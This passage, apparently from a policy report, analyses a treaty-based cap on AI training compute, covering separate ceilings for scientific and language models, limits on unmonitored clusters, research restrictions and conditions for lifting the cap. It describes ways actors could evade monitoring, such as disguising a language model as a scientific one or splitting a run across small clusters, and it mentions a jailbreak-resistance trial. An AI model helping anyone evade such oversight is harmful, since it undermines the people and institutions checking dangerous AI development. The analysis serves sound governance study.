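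| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters (9.4 × 10²²) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | ESMC, middle size (2.2 × 10²²) |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | GraphCast (8.5 × 10²¹) |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | AlphaFold 2 (3 × 10²¹) |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | ESM2-150M (10²¹) |

If the ceiling were cut tenfold each year, it would fall below AlphaFold 2's compute after two and a half years. There is even less room to lower the limit on post-training. One threefold cut would bring it to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than the main phase of the Indic language project used.

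The table exaggerates the harm if scientific models become more efficient too. If the compute needed to train an equivalent of AlphaFold 2 fell by a third each year, a team would feel the cuts less, and if it fell by two-thirds, the team would not feel them at all. Protein and DNA models with a few hundred million parameters now beat much larger ones on prediction tests, which is some evidence of such gains. But many advances in language models, such as better selection of web text or reinforcement learning on programming problems, would not help models of the atmosphere or DNA. Scientists also tend to use efficiency gains to attempt harder problems, such as designing whole genomes, rather than simply repeat old work with less compute.

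Once the two lines meet, members could stop lowering the ceiling and accept that permitted runs will become more dangerous. They could keep lowering it and lose the science, which would weaken one of the main reasons for smaller countries to join. Or they could set different ceilings for different fields, which seems best. The ceiling for models trained on text and code would keep falling, while weather, materials and similar fields would keep a higher limit, because better methods for language models do not make a weather model any more general.

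With separate ceilings, the operator's main job would change from counting operations to checking data. An applicant could pass off a language model as a scientific one, so inspectors would have to examine the training data before the run and test the finished model. Biology would need its own rules, since a falling compute limit would not stop small models from helping to design pathogens.

### Enforcing a small number

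A facility can meter its own chips about as well at 10²² FLOP as at 10²⁵. Outside the facility, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds fall, inspectors will still be able to track newly made chips but will no longer be able to find hidden ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. If the ceiling fell so far that 100 hidden chips became a serious threat, inspectors would have perhaps 20 times as many sites to consider.

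Clusters that are allowed to go unmonitored become a problem sooner than hidden ones. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would take six months to perform 10²³ FLOP and five years to perform 10²⁴. To keep the five-year delay, members would have to shrink the unmonitored cluster as fast as they cut the ceiling. After a sixteenfold cut, nobody could own more than one H100 without monitoring. Members would reach that point in two and a half years if they cut the ceiling threefold each year (r = 3), and in about 14 months if they cut it tenfold (r = 10).

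Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100s, though they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find already. Barnett adds that developers may learn to train one model across many small clusters, each legal by itself. Limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might prevent this. If not, governments could ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but a capable adversary might disguise them.

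Each further cut to a shared facility's ceiling therefore brings less benefit unless the rules outside become stricter too. If the facility refuses a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, the team could do it on 16 chips of its own in about three months. The facility could still refuse in order to avoid helping, but this would do very little to stop the work.

### Limiting research to slow the decline

The alternative to lowering the ceiling indefinitely is to reduce r. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or reduces the compute they need. A division of the technical body would sort restricted work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

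They give three reasons. Steady progress at r = 3 would eventually bring dangerous training within reach of consumer computers, which governments probably could not monitor and should not want to monitor. A sudden advance could come with little warning. And a new approach to AI that needed far less computation would make a compute ceiling irrelevant.

Barnett thinks governments would need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method. This is a reason to impose research limits early. Members can, however, raise a ceiling at any time if it proves too strict.

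Small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that large improvements mostly depend on scale. If so, a hard cap would itself slow progress, and a ban would be less necessary. Members could start with the ceiling and the approved list, measure how fast models in the monitored band improve, and restrict research further if progress stayed quick.

Enforcement would be intrusive. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and they propose that officials interview these people and protect whistleblowers. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it. But nuclear weapons research needed rare materials and large laboratories, whereas a useful experiment on training data can take 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about seven hours on one H100.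 Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would also lose much of their effect once AI systems could do the research.

### When should members relax the cap?

A cap also needs a way to end or loosen. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on arms and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None specified conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

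Finke grades possible conditions for raising a compute limit by how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and familiar, but it scores low on accuracy because the danger may not have passed by then. Developers could also spend the final years preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is easy to check, but it would be little evidence that stronger models are safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident.

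Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke grades high for accuracy. It covers technical safety and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Members might require models above some level of ability to resist all attempts to make them produce harmful answers. This would be a demanding requirement. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model and none got it to answer all ten test questions, but when its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

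Scher and colleagues suggest similar conditions, including strong safeguards against misuse and a record of several years in which researchers have solved problems in controlling AI. An independent panel could judge whether members had met the conditions, but Finke warns that governments may weigh unemployment, war and human extinction differently from the panel and refuse to be bound by its judgment.

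Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, only 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

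A five-year term works better for negotiation than for setting the ceiling. If r = 3 and there are no reviews during the term, the headroom rule would require a ceiling at 1/243 of the dangerous level. The term also gives a country that dislikes the cap a reason to block any conditions and wait for the cap to expire. Extending the cap automatically until members agreed would remove that incentive, but it would also make some countries less willing to sign.

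Members who raise the ceiling should account for better methods, which loosen even a fixed ceiling. If members double the ceiling every year while the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds, the capability they allow grows as fast as if they had raised the ceiling sixfold each year and methods had not improved.
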